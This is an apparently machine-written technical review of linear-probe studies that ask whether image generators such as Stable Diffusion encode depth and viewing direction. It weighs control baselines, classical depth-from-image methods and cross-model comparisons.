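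The depth scores have a different problem. An RMSE means little unless one knows how much the labels vary, and the paper doesn't report how the researchers scaled the MiDaS maps or what a constant prediction would score. If they scaled the maps to a standard deviation of 1, a constant prediction would score 1, and the errors would correspond roughly to an R² of 0.10 for the randomised network, 0.29 for the autoencoder and 0.78 for the trained model.

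The moved maps give a hint here too. After a shift of the same size, depth maps differed from the originals by a median RMSE of 1.02. For two maps with the same average, the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If the shift leaves a correlation of 0.5, $\sigma$ is 1.02 and the randomised network barely beats a constant. If it leaves 0.7, $\sigma$ is about 1.32 and the probe on the randomised network explains almost half of the variance. Depth maps are smooth, so either value is plausible. Chen and colleagues published their code and probe weights, so anyone who regenerates the pictures can settle the question by scoring the average depth as a prediction.

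### What the randomised network rules out

Randomising the weights removes everything the network learned but keeps the architecture, the number of activations and the probe. When the trained network scores much better, the extra accuracy must depend on training. Chen and colleagues ran the control because a probe with so many activations to choose from might find a spurious pattern, and it is a sensible check for that problem.

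The comparison with a randomised network does much less to answer the objection. Training teaches a generator about edges, textures, objects and noise all at once, and this comparison cannot separate depth from the rest. The objection concerns networks that represent images *well*, and nobody thinks a randomised network does, so its failure is not a counterexample to the strong form of the objection.

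The paper doesn't say which latents the randomised network received, so the control may also have been easier to beat than it looks. The labels describe pictures that the trained model made. If the randomised copy received the trained model's latents from those runs, its input at step 15 was a nearly finished picture. But if the copy ran all 15 steps by itself, its latent never became that picture, and even a layer that preserved its input perfectly would have given a linear probe almost no information about the labels.

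The paper also leaves out how the researchers drew the random weights, which can matter. He, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, tried several distributions while reconstructing pictures from an untrained network. Most gave results that looked the same, but weights with a standard deviation of 1 visibly spoiled the reconstruction.

### What untrained networks keep

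He and colleagues' main result is a reason to be cautious about random baselines. They trained networks to reconstruct input pictures from the activations of VGG16, a convolutional network for classifying photographs, using one network for a trained version of VGG16 and another for an untrained version. The untrained version gave better reconstructions, and its advantage grew in deeper layers. They concluded that learning to classify makes a network discard whatever doesn't help with classification, while random filters pass on nearly everything.

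This is less surprising given that the deepest layer they tested outputs 115,200 numbers for a picture of 154,587, which leaves plenty of room to keep the contents. Stable Diffusion has even more room, since a layer with 16 by 16 positions and 1,280 activations at each outputs 327,680 numbers, 20 times as many as the latent contains.

A many-layered reconstruction network is a much more powerful readout than a linear probe, so He and colleagues' result concerns what information is present, not how easy it is to use. *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022) reports results with a simpler readout, a linear classifier, on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object. Linear classifiers got 3.4 per cent of test pictures right when given raw pixels and 10.3 per cent when given 4,096 activations from untrained networks, although the pixels supplied about 37 times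 as many numbers. The random layers had therefore made some of the pictures' content easier to read. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reviews earlier work that suggests why. Even when its filters are random, a convolutional layer followed by pooling, which merges neighbouring outputs, responds to particular spatial frequencies and tolerates small shifts.

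Sanghavi found the same effect with spatial labels. Sanghavi used a linear probe to predict which patches of a photograph contained an object boundary, and scored it by average precision. Random guessing scores about 0.34, the share of test patches with a boundary. In an untrained vision transformer, the probe scored 0.39 before the first layer and 0.60 after three layers. Training the transformer raised the best score to 0.83, so the untrained transformer achieved about half of the trained one's improvement over random guessing.

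For depth, the untrained transformer came even closer to the trained one. Its best probe was off by about 1.07 metres on average, compared with 0.875 metres for the trained network's, so training removed less than a fifth of the error. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, training halved the error. The two studies use different error measures, pictures and architectures, and Sanghavi's network received clean photographs and an explicit code for each patch's position. Even so, "worse than a random network" is plainly a very different standard in the two studies.

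*From Recovery to Drop-off* gives another reason not to read the difference between two networks' linear scores as an amount of depth information. The difference reflects both how much depth each model represents and how linearly the model encodes it, so the study uses linear scores only to support comparisons within one model. A randomised network might preserve every depth cue in the latent and still give a linear probe nothing usable. Chen and colleagues' control therefore supports only the modest conclusion that training made depth information much more usable by a linear probe. A tougher control would feed the trained model's latents to several random copies, with weights of different magnitudes, and report the best score.

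### Noise in place of activations

Some researchers use an even simpler control and replace the activations with random numbers. In *Geometry Without Coordinates*, Doğan, Leuze and Schöttl (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to turn laser scans of streets into depth maps, maps of object classes or maps of individual objects, depending on the prompt. They attached the network's activations to the points of the scan and fitted a linear probe to predict each point's class. As a control, they drew Gaussian noise with the same average and spread as each activation.

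The measure was mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, it divides the number of points that both the probe and the label assign to the class by the number that at least one of them does, then averages over classes. The probes were fitted on ten samples and tested on ten others. The best probe on real activations reached 0.231, while those on noise scored between 0.034 and 0.038.

They also report a more striking gap, between about 0.36 to 0.65 for real activations and 0.08 for noise. This was a quick check in which they fitted and scored the probe on the same sample, so memorisation could have raised the scores. They therefore ran the comparison at the narrowest layers, which have 320 activations per position.

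Width matters because a linear fit can pick up chance correlations. If you fit $c$ columns of pure noise to $n$ independent data points by least squares, you can expect to explain about $c/(n-1)$ of the variance in those points. With 4,000 points, that is 8 per cent for 320 columns and 32 per cent for 1,280. In a wide layer, chance may therefore account for much of a good score for real activations, and noise may score well too, so the gap between them is less informative. Chance correlations don't carry over to new data at any width, so the held-out scores are better evidence, even though they are smaller.

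Passing this control shows only that the probe's flexibility does not explain its score. The noise contains nothing from the input, so even an untrained network that kept part of the picture should beat it. Doğan and colleagues also take the low noise score as confirmation that their probes do not exploit the geometry of the projection (where each point lands in the camera's view). They withheld the coordinates from the probe, but real activations can encode a position in the image and noise cannot, so the control does not rule this out. The experiment also provides little evidence about depth in image generators, because the labels are object classes and the network receives measured depth as an input.

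A noise control would score about the same as a constant prediction on Chen and colleagues' test pictures. That score would at least give their RMSE the reference point it lacks.

### The image autoencoder

The autoencoder is a more demanding control because it was trained on images and its decoder has to produce the finished image from the latent. Chen and colleagues probed its self-attention layer, the same kind of layer they probed in the diffusion model.

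At step 15, when the latent is finished, the autoencoder comes much closer to the trained diffusion model on saliency than on depth. It closes 75 per cent of the gap between the randomised network and the trained model for saliency (0.41 out of 0.55), but only 23 per cent for depth (0.11 out of 0.48). The randomised network's saliency Dice of 0.30 is doubtful, but if we replace it with the estimated 0.58 for marking everything as salient, the autoencoder still closes about half of the gap.

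The objection is therefore much stronger against the saliency result. Most of the mask can be decoded from a network that only compresses and rebuilds pictures. Chen and colleagues noticed that some of their pictures had a sharp object in front of a blurred background, as in a portrait photograph. In those pictures, a layer that registers local sharpness would pick out the object without representing distance.

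For depth, the autoencoder comes closest in the experiment to a counterexample to the strong form of the objection. Its activations contain enough information to produce a detailed picture, yet a linear probe gets little depth from them. The comparison isn't quite even, since the autoencoder had only one layer to probe, while the diffusion model's error of 0.47 comes from one of the best of its 16 layers. But this hardly matters here, because even the worst of the six diffusion layers for which the paper lists exact errors had an error of 0.594, far below the autoencoder's 0.84.

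An objector can answer that a good representation must organise a picture's details as well as store them, and that nothing in the autoencoder's training requires this. That seems fair, but the objection began with the observation that the activations determine the picture, and the autoencoder shows that this is not enough to make depth linearly readable. The objector now has to explain what else makes a representation "good", without building a representation of the scene's three-dimensional structure into the definition.

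The results at step 5 are weaker evidence about the objection. The autoencoder fails at both tasks there, while the diffusion model already does nearly as well as at the end. But only the diffusion model is trained to handle noisy latents. The autoencoder's failure shows that depth isn't easy to decode from a noisy latent, but it doesn't show whether the diffusion model has anything beyond a good guess at the clean latent.

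### Position, shuffled maps and the raw latent

The paper does not control for position in the image, although the bottom of a scene is usually nearer to the camera than the top. Sanghavi suspects that the untrained transformer's depth score came mainly from this pattern.

Position is easy to decode from Stable Diffusion's activations. Using 500 photographs, Loos and Linhardt tested whether a linear probe could identify the row and column a set of activations came from. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time in the layers with coarser grids, including the block of 16 by 16 layers in the enlarging half, where Chen and colleagues found their lowest depth error.

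The network can get position information from the padding at its borders. Convolutional layers often surround their input with zeros so that the output keeps its size, and units near the edge can detect these zeros. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) found that position became much harder to recover from VGG16 when this padding was removed. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), by Islam, Kowal and colleagues, confirmed that zero padding leads networks to encode absolute position and that they do not encode it without the padding.

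A randomised copy of the network has the same padding, but a linear probe may not be able to read position from it as easily. If so, the trained network would score better for a reason unrelated to the scene. Chen and colleagues argue that their saliency probes are unlikely to have memorised where objects lie, because the pictures show people, vehicles, furniture, animals and machinery. But these different objects can still appear in similar places, since most of them stand on the ground and photographers tend to put them near the middle.

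The missing predictor would be easy to build by averaging the 246 training depth maps at each position and using the result as the prediction for every test picture. If a constant prediction has an RMSE of 1 and the average map explains 30 per cent of the variance, the map's RMSE is 0.84, the same as the autoencoder's. In that case, the autoencoder's "weak depth information" might be only position. The trained model's RMSE of 0.47 would still be much lower. To match it, the average map would have to explain 78 per cent of the variance, which is hard to believe for pictures as different as hotel rooms, streets and motorbikes.

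Chen and colleagues also report no test with shuffled depth maps. A probe's error on shuffled maps should be close to the error from always predicting the average map. A much lower error would suggest a fault in the experiment, such as near-duplicate pictures in the training and test sets.

They report no probe on the raw latent either. A weighted sum of the four numbers in each latent cell would be an unfair probe, because a cell corresponds to only 8 by 8 pixels and a self-attention layer can use the whole picture. A fairer probe would use a window of the latent around each position. A window of 18 by 18 cells contains 1,296 numbers, about as many as the widest layers supply, and covers 144 by 144 pixels. To cover the whole picture, the probe would need all 16,384 numbers of the latent at every position, and 246 pictures are very few for fitting that many weights.

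## How much depth can be read from the image alone

For the objection to hold, the depth cues in a picture must be easy to extract, because a linear probe can't use them otherwise. Computer vision researchers began predicting distances from simple measurements of pictures, without a pretrained network, about two decades before Chen and colleagues' experiment. They found that a rough average distance for a whole scene is easy to estimate and that fine surface relief is hard. A full depth map is somewhere in between.

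### One distance for the whole picture

Torralba and Oliva (2001), in *Global Depth Perception from Familiar Scene Structure*, predicted a picture's mean depth, the average distance from the observer to the main parts of the scene. Their method does not recognise objects. It applies 40 filters to the picture, each of which responds to light and dark stripes of a particular width and direction, and keeps a short summary of how strongly they respond in each broad region. For a new picture with summary $a$, the predicted depth is a weighted average of the depths $d_i$ of the training pictures:

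$$D = \frac{\sum_i d_i\, K(a - a_i)}{\sum_i K(a - a_i)}$$

The weight $K$ is large when a training picture's summary $a_i$ is close to $a$. If only two training pictures are at all similar, one at 10 metres with a weight of 3 and one at 20 metres with a weight of 1, the prediction is 12.5 metres.

The training set had more than 4,000 pictures, from close-ups of objects to views over several kilometres, and Torralba and Oliva supplied the distances themselves. When they sorted test pictures by predicted depth, the order had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the order people gave (identical orders would score 1). For the half of the pictures on which the method was most confident, predicted and reported depths had a correlation of 0.92. A version trained on scenes with people in them predicted the height of people's heads in the picture to within a factor of two in 83 per cent of test scenes,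 without detecting faces or bodies. Since a head's height in the picture depends on its distance, the distance was also right to within a factor of two.

Mean depth would not help much in predicting Chen and colleagues' labels. Those labels come from MiDaS, which gives only relative depth, so the probe has to recover which parts of the scene are nearer than others, and a single number for the whole image does not contain that information.

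Texture is also an awkward cue, because roughness suggests "far" in a city but "near" in a forest. A close-up of a door is mostly smooth, while a view across a city is broken up by windows and roofs. In nature, texture gets smoother with distance as grass and bark give way to hills. If each scene were simply rough or smooth, and built or natural, this would be the two-pixel world again. The two facts together would settle whether the scene is far away, but a logistic readout of both would get no usable information if all four combinations were equally common. A linear readout may therefore be unable to use a cue that people find obvious, though it would not fail completely on real pictures, which offer other cues, such as a long horizon line.

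### Brightness and surface relief

Perhaps the simplest depth cue is that darker pixels tend to be farther away. Potetz and Lee found this pattern in one study and, in the later *Scaling Laws in Natural Scenes and the Inference of 3D Shape*, attributed it to shadows. The gaps between leaves and the folds in a cloth lie deeper than their surroundings and receive less light.

To measure how much such cues help, Potetz and Lee scanned outdoor scenes with a laser that recorded both brightness and distance. They chose 28 sections that each showed a single kind of surface, such as a church front, a rock pile or foliage. They then removed the fine detail from the distance maps and tried to restore it by applying linear filters to the brightness images. The restored maps had 2.2 per cent less mean squared error than the blurred ones. An older method, shape recipes, reduced the error by 1.3 per cent.

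These gains are tiny, and a better linear method could not have added much. Potetz and Lee also fitted filters directly to the correct distances, which gives a loose upper bound on what linear filters can achieve. On average, their method reached 44 per cent of that bound. This suggests that even the best linear filters would have removed only about 5 per cent of the error, though this estimate is rough because it divides one average by another. Some of the remaining error came from noise in the scans.

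Potetz and Lee could also separate shading from shadow, because the two cues correspond to different mathematical parts of the filter and they could switch off either one. Shading reveals the slope of a surface, because a face turned toward the light is brighter than one turned away. Shadow relates brightness to depth itself. It accounted for 72 per cent of the improvement overall, 96 per cent in foliage, and 35 per cent on statues and building fronts.

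This experiment is the closest thing in the older literature to a linear probe on raw pixels, and it offers little support for the objection. But it doesn't test whether coarse layout can be read from the image alone, because the blurred map already supplied that layout.

Other statistics of natural scenes concern where depth changes. Saad, Mittal and colleagues, in *Three-Dimensional Natural Scene Statistics*, found that differences in brightness and distance between random pairs of points are highly dependent on each other. According to *Scene statistics in 3D natural environments*, a strong brightness edge is much more likely where depth jumps than on a surface of even depth. A readout could use these patterns to find the outlines of objects, but it would need more information to tell which side of an outline is nearer.

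### A full depth map from hand-made measurements

Saxena, Chung and Ng, in *Learning Depth from Single Monocular Images*, tried to estimate the whole depth map. They collected 425 pictures of forests, campus areas and indoor places, along with distances measured by a laser scanner, and kept a quarter for testing.

"Learning Depth from Single Monocular Images" divides each picture into small patches and applies 17 filters that respond to texture, edges and haze. For each filter, it sums the absolute responses over the patch and, separately, the squared responses, which gives 34 numbers per patch. These numbers are often not enough to determine the depth, since a clear blue patch might be sky or part of a blue object. The method therefore also includes the numbers for the four neighbouring patches, repeats the measurements at two coarser scales, and adds four summaries of the column containing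 the patch, for a total of 19 sets of 34, or 646 numbers per patch.

The model predicts the logarithm of distance as a weighted sum of the 646 numbers. A smoothing step then makes the depths of neighbouring patches more similar. Apart from the smoothing, this is a linear probe on hand-designed features, with slightly more inputs than Chen and colleagues' probes on layers with 640 activations per position.

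Saxena and colleagues fitted separate weights for each row of the picture, so without any measurements the model can only predict one fixed depth per row. This baseline is in effect an average depth map that ignores differences between left and right. The table gives the average error both as a base-10 logarithm and as a factor. A factor of 2 means that a wall at 10 metres might be predicted at 5 or 20.

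| Measurements given to the model | Average error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| None (one depth per row) | 0.295 | 1.97 |
| Patch and neighbours, finest scale only | 0.171 | 1.48 |
| Patch without neighbours, three scales | 0.162 | 1.45 |
| Patch and neighbours, three scales | 0.144 | 1.39 |
| The same, plus the column | 0.133 | 1.36 |

A variant that copes better with sharp depth edges reached 0.132 overall and did best indoors, at 0.084.

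These results are good evidence for the objector's premise. Saxena and colleagues' hand-made measurements removed 55 per cent of the error left after predicting depth from row alone. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the probe on the trained network had about half the error of the probe on the randomised one. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the pictures, labels and error measures all differ. But Saxena and colleagues used no neural network and had only about 320 pictures for fitting. An image-only baseline of this kind might also do well on Chen and colleagues' pictures, but they did not run one.

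However, the features come from processing the raw pixels. Taking absolute values and squares turns an edge of either polarity into a positive number, much as the two contrast detectors did in the two-pixel world. The multiscale measurements combine evidence from a wide area. Saxena and colleagues chose these operations because they knew how perspective and haze affect texture. The result therefore shows that depth becomes fairly easy to read after some generic processing. A generator that had learned only good texture and edge features could plausibly pass a depth probe, though it may not reach the trained model's score.

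Saxena and colleagues give no score for predicting the same depth everywhere, so their study shows how much the measurements improve on the row average but not how much of the depth map comes from position in the picture. Their camera was level, which makes rows more informative than they would be in pictures taken at arbitrary angles.

### Height in the picture as a distance gauge

Even a network that researchers trained specifically to produce depth maps may depend heavily on vertical position. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, studied MonoDepth, which estimates a full depth map from one picture, in a version trained on KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. They considered two ways of working out the distance $Z$ to a car on the road:

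$$Z = \frac{f}{h}H \qquad\text{and}\qquad Z = \frac{f}{y}Y$$

In the formula on the left, $H$ is the car's real height, $h$ is its height in the picture and $f$ is the focal length. The formula on the right is the earlier floor rule, where $Y$ is the camera's height above the road and $y$ is the distance in the picture between the horizon and the point where the car touches the road. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall that appears 100 pixels tall is 7.5 metres away. A camera 1.5 metres up and a contact point 100 pixels below the horizon also give 7.5 metres, as in the floor example.

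In ordinary driving footage, a car's size and its vertical position in the picture indicate the same distance. To test the two cues separately, the researchers cut cars out of some pictures and pasted them into others. In one set of test pictures, the pasted car's size and position both changed as they would at one to three times its original distance, and MonoDepth's estimates were close to correct. When the car moved up the picture but stayed the same size, MonoDepth slightly overestimated the distance, and its estimates varied more. When the car shrank but its point of contact with the road stayed in place, the estimated distance did not change.

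The floor rule only works if the network can locate the horizon, and MonoDepth only partly tracks changes in the horizon's position. When the horizon in ordinary KITTI pictures was higher or lower than usual, the horizon implied by the depth map moved by only 0.60 times as much on average. When van Dijk and de Croon imitated a tilted camera by cropping pictures at different heights, it moved by 0.71 times as much. Suppose the camera in the example above tilts up a little and the horizon drops by 20 pixels. The car is still 7.5 metres away and still touches the road 100 pixels below the horizon, but this point is now 120 pixels below the old horizon. A fixed rule based on image rows would give 6.25 metres, and one that corrected for 60 per cent of the shift would give about 6.9 metres. As expected, the simulated tilt changed MonoDepth's estimates of the distance to obstacles.

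The network also needed a clear edge where an object meets the ground. When the researchers pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, MonoDepth treated them as flat road. When they painted a dark shadow underneath, it detected both, although the depth map showed the fridge only up to the gap between its two doors.

The experiment used one network trained on one set of pictures, so it cannot show how MiDaS or Stable Diffusion works, and van Dijk and de Croon say they don't know whether their findings extend to other estimators. The floor rule also assumes upright objects on level ground. Saxena, Sun and Ng list mountains, staircases, arches and rooftops among the scenes that break this assumption, and a varied set of pictures such as Chen and colleagues' is likely to include some. The experiment does establish that a detailed and fairly accurate depth map can come from a process that relies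 mostly on positions in the picture.

The formula is easy to compute, but its input is harder to obtain. To apply it to a car, one has to find where the tyres meet the road and then assign that depth to the whole car, including the roof, which is much higher in the picture. A row average would give the roof the depth of whatever usually appears at that height, and a weighted sum of pixels cannot trace the car's outline. If a linear probe on a generator's activations gives the roof and tyres the same depth, the network must already have grouped them. This grouping is an accomplishment, but a critic can accept it without agreeing that the network has a model of three-dimensional space.

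### Holding the layout fixed

Vertical position is hard to control for in ordinary pictures because it varies along with depth. Ding's rendered scenes avoid this problem for a different property, the direction from which the camera views the scene. Each scene has a red sphere and a blue sphere of equal size on a chequered floor, with a fixed light that casts shadows. The camera moves around them, and for every camera position the renderer adjusts the focal length and aim until the centres of both spheres land on the same two pixels. A readout can therefore decode the direction only from perspective, apparent size, shading, shadows or the floor, not from where the spheres are in the picture.

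Ding's label is the camera's horizontal viewing direction, measured from the perpendicular to the line between the spheres. The 48 scenes differ in the size and spacing of the spheres. Ding used 33 for fitting, 7 for choosing settings and 8 for testing. In the fitting scenes, the cameras lie on six circles that, seen from above, pass through both spheres. The main test uses 14 views from each of four ellipses around the pair in each test scene, for a total of 448 pictures.

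Four of the eight frozen models are image generators: PixArt-α, DiT-XL/2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5) and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3). Of the other four, DINOv2 and MAE learned from pictures without captions, and the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP learned to match pictures with text. Each generator receives the latent of a rendered picture with some noise mixed in, and Ding records its activations without generating an image. For each sphere, Ding averages the activations over a small square at its centre that always lies inside its outline, then joins the two spheres' averages into one list.

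A linear readout uses this list to predict the cosine and sine of the direction. If it predicts 0.5 and 0.87, for example, the decoded direction is about 60 degrees. The readout predicts the cosine and sine instead of the angle itself because 359 degrees and 1 degree are nearly the same direction but very different numbers.

The geometric baseline is a small neural network that predicts the same two numbers without using any activations. Its inputs are the position and area of each sphere in the picture and the area, offset and shape of the sphere's shadow. Ding also fitted linear versions of this baseline and a linear readout of each model's input embedding, which represents the picture before the first layer processes it.

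Ding groups the test pictures by the distance from each test camera to the nearest camera used for fitting, measured in units of the spacing between the spheres. A test camera is within coverage if this distance is below 0.25 and outside coverage if it is at least 0.5. With spheres 3 metres apart, these limits would be 75 centimetres and 1.5 metres. Of the 448 test pictures, 200 are within coverage and 203 are outside, and Ding leaves the other 45 out of the main comparison. The table gives average errors in degrees, for which random guessing would give 90.

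| Source of the readout | Within coverage | Outside coverage | Model's input, within | Model's input, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 4.5 | 6.5 | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 20.6 | 73.0 |
| SD 1.5 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 28.6 | 78.7 |
| SD3 | 6.5 | 22.3 | 40.1 | 81.9 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 20.0 | 96.2 |
| MAE | 2.1 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 77.8 |
| CLIP | 2.6 | 8.0 | 16.2 | 97.8 |
| SigLIP | 3.0 | 7.5 | 19.3 | 79.8 |
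| Geometric baseline, linear | 9.3 | 101.6 | – | – |
| Geometric baseline, neural network | 2.4 | 63.4 | – | – |

Within coverage, the baseline, a neural network with a handful of measurements, does as well as the best models, which supports Ding's worry about probes tested only there. Outside coverage, the baseline's error rises to 63 degrees, while seven models stay between 6 and 8 and SD3 reaches 22. The estimates are uncertain because there are only eight test scenes, but the 95 per cent intervals for the baseline (46 to 78 degrees) and SD3 (17 to 29) don't overlap, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

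### What the coverage test settles

For the sphere scenes, the probes cannot have recovered only those sphere and shadow measurements, because they kept working where every readout of the measurements failed. Readouts of the input failed there too, with errors of 73 to 98 degrees, so the models' layers had put direction into a more usable form.

However, the input readouts were at a disadvantage. Each received only the small squares at the centres of the spheres, which at the input contain no floor and no shadow on the floor. By the later layers, the network could have brought information from the rest of the picture into those squares. Part of the gap between a model and its input therefore comes from how much of the picture each readout could use. A readout of the whole input picture would have been a fairer comparison, but it would need far more weights than 33 scenes could reliably determine.

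The baseline's failure also has two possible causes. The measurements may contain too little information about direction outside coverage, or they may contain enough but the fitted formula extrapolates badly. Small neural networks often do badly on inputs unlike those they were fitted on. A programmer who knew the camera equations might be able to work out the direction from the same measurements at any position. So the result shows that the activations, unlike the measurements, contain direction in a form that a weighted sum can recover at new camera positions.

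Ding's baseline also leaves out cues that a critic could reasonably add. It includes no measurements of the floor, where the lines between the tiles converge in a way that depends on the camera. When Ding changed the floor from scene to scene, PixArt-α's error outside coverage rose from 6.5 to 39.8 degrees and DINOv2's from 6.8 to 16.7. PixArt-α's error within coverage also rose, to 9.7 degrees, so part of the increase may have come from the readout being harder to fit. But the simplest explanation is that the readouts had relied partly on a regular floor. Changing the light or the colours of the spheres had a much smaller effect, and neither model's error outside coverage exceeded 12 degrees.

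The four models that do not generate images passed as easily as the generators, with errors outside coverage between 6.2 and 8.0 degrees. This is roughly what the objector predicted. Ding's experiment therefore undermines one deflationary explanation of the probes, that the readouts recover only a few measurements, but it supports another, because what they recover does not seem to depend on learning to make pictures.

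### Cylinders, cubes and household objects

The models' advantage shrinks or disappears when the spheres give way to other shapes. Within coverage, the readouts from PixArt-α and DINOv2 were off by less than 5 degrees on every simple shape. The errors outside coverage were very different:

| Objects in the scene | PixArt-α | DINOv2 | Geometric baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 6.5 | 6.8 | 63.4 |
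| Cubes aligned with fixed directions in the scene | 9.8 | 31.7 | 79.1 |
| Cubes aligned with the line between the objects | 34.3 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Cylinders | 67.8 | 54.6 | 86.5 |
| Scanned household objects | 94.4 | 47.5 | 42.2 |

Ding has a plausible explanation for the cylinders and for the cubes aligned with the pair. Along the fitting circles, the visible amount of a cylinder's top varies with the viewing direction, so the readout can use it as a cue. But the visible amount also depends on the camera's height. Outside coverage, each test camera's elevation differs from that of every fitting camera near the same direction, and the cue becomes misleading. Cubes aligned with fixed directions do not offer this shortcut, because the pair's orientation differs from scene to scene and the same face can belong to different viewing directions.

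If this explanation is right, the readout used a shortcut whenever it had one, which is what critics of probing worry about. It also means that nobody can tell from these data whether the readouts fail at unfamiliar positions in general or only at unfamiliar elevations, because the two coincide.

Defenders can point to another measurement, in which Ding tried to use the cosine and sine of the viewing direction to predict how activations change along a camera path, with one pair of activation patterns for all scenes. In PixArt-α, the patterns fitted on spheres explained 22 per cent of this variation in cylinder scenes, compared with 35 per cent for patterns fitted on cylinders. The network therefore responds to viewing direction in partly the same way for both shapes, even though the cylinder readout relied on something else. But Ding notes that any image cue that varies with direction in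 the same way in every scene would also produce shared patterns.

The scanned-object scenes are the hardest case and the most like ordinary pictures. Each shows two household objects on a textured floor under realistic lighting. No shared pair of patterns worked well for any of the seven models tested, which did not include DiT-XL/2. PixArt-α and SD3 did worse than random guessing outside coverage, with errors of 94 and 108 degrees. SD 1.5 and MAE had the smallest errors, at 14 and 22 degrees. The SD 1.5 result is somewhat encouraging for Chen and colleagues' case, since they studied models from the same family.

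Beating the geometric baseline means less for scanned objects than it did for spheres. The baseline is off by 49 degrees even within coverage, because the area of an irregular object depends on its shape as well as on the camera, so a model that beats it may just be better at handling irregular shapes. When Ding fitted readouts within a single scene, where the objects stay the same, the errors within coverage were only 2.6 degrees for the baseline, 2.9 for PixArt-α and 2.2 for DINOv2. Outside coverage all three failed, and PixArt-α (84 degrees) and DINOv2 (70) did worse than the baseline (49).

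Viewing direction also differs from depth, and a network might encode one well and the other badly. Researchers could test depth in a similar way by fitting a probe on pictures from level cameras and testing it on pictures from tilted ones. If the probe relied on image rows, its errors would have a predictable size and direction, as in the car example. A suitable baseline would combine row averages with measurements like those of Saxena and colleagues, because these already recover much of a depth map without a trained network.

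## Whether every good image representation yields depth

In Ding's comparison, four models that do not generate images encoded the camera's direction about as well as most of the generators. An objector would expect the same for depth, because the objection assumes that depth is easy to extract from any good representation of a picture. If that is right, networks trained for other purposes, such as recognising objects, should yield depth about as readily as Stable Diffusion does, and no network that represents pictures well should yield it poorly.

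### One depth probe, many models

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, tested both predictions on publicly available models. They kept each model frozen and fitted the same kind of probe to its activations. For indoor scenes, they fitted the probes on about 24,000 photographs from NYU Depth V2. A depth camera recorded the distances, so the labels did not come from an estimator such as MiDaS. For objects, they used NAVI, which pairs photographs with accurate three-dimensional models, and rescaled the depths so that each object's nearest point was 0 and its farthest was 1.

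Their probe is a small nonlinear convolutional network that combines activations from three stages of the model. They saw no reason to require a linear encoding of depth, and they thought a model might spread the information over several layers. A good score from such a flexible probe is weaker evidence than the same score from a linear probe, but a poor score is more informative because the flexible probe had a better chance of finding any depth information present.

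The table gives root mean squared errors for depth and for surface direction, which is the way the surface at each pixel faces (a floor faces up, for example). MiDaS is a larger network than the other transformers listed.

| Model | Training task | Depth of scenes (metres) | Depth of objects (0 to 1) | Surface direction in scenes (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised, no captions | 0.331 | 0.076 | 22.4 |
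| DeiT III | Classifying pictures | 0.424 | 0.096 | 29.4 |
| iBOT | Self-supervised, no captions | 0.464 | 0.103 | 26.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Generating pictures | 0.480 | 0.109 | 24.7 |
| DINO | Self-supervised, no captions | 0.507 | 0.104 | 28.4 |
| MiDaS | Estimating depth | 0.530 | 0.100 | 28.5 |
| SAM | Outlining objects | 0.567 | 0.121 | 26.9 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 0.660 | 0.157 | 30.3 |
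| SigLIP | Matching pictures with captions | 0.719 | 0.157 | 35.0 |
| CLIP | Matching pictures with captions | 0.945 | 0.199 | 35.3 |

The evidence supports the first prediction. El Banani and colleagues list scene-depth results for 24 models besides Stable Diffusion, counting different sizes and versions separately. Ten of them, none of which generates pictures, had a lower error than Stable Diffusion. On surface direction, Stable Diffusion came second to DINOv2. DINOv2's makers used several benchmark collections, including NYU Depth V2, to select its training pictures, which may have helped it on scenes, though it also came first on the NAVI objects.

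The results count against the second prediction. El Banani and colleagues describe the depth maps from CLIP and MAE as blurry and inaccurate, and suspect that the probes found little more than rough regularities such as "floor pixels are close". With CLIP, the predicted distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true one for 52 per cent of pixels, compared with 93 per cent with DINOv2. The researchers didn't test an untrained network or an average depth map, so we can't tell how much better CLIP did than either of those would.

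An objector could reply that CLIP does not represent pictures well, since a network can match a photograph with the caption "a dog on a sofa" without recording where the sofa is. This reply is less convincing for MAE, which learned to reconstruct pictures with three quarters of their patches hidden. The objector also cannot blame MAE's data or size for its higher error on scenes. MAE, DINO and iBOT are vision transformers of the same size, trained on the same pictures, and iBOT's error is 30 per cent lower than MAE's.

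CLIP's failure also depends on its architecture. El Banani and colleagues compared two CLIP models trained on the same captioned pictures. The vision transformer had an error of 0.935 metres, while ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had an error of 0.529 metres. The researchers concluded that neither the training data, the training task, the architecture nor the use of altered training pictures explains the poor scores by itself.

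The MiDaS result is a reason for caution about the whole ranking. MiDaS was trained to estimate depth, yet its activations gave a higher error on scenes than those of DeiT III, which was trained to classify photographs. This may be partly because MiDaS learned relative inverse depth, while the probe had to predict metres. Whatever the cause, it would be wrong to conclude that MiDaS represents depth less well than DeiT III. The scores measure how well a particular readout can use a network's activations, which can depend on things unrelated to how much the network has learned about space.

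### Questions about pairs of regions

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, used a linear probe and asked simpler questions. They took two marked regions of a photograph, such as a chair and a cupboard, and averaged the model's activations over each region to get two lists of numbers, $v_A$ and $v_B$. To decide whether region A is farther away, a linear classifier computes

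$$s = w^\top (v_A - v_B) + b$$

and answers "yes" if $s$ is positive. For questions in which the order of the regions makes no difference, such as whether both lie on the same plane, they replaced $v_A - v_B$ with its absolute value.

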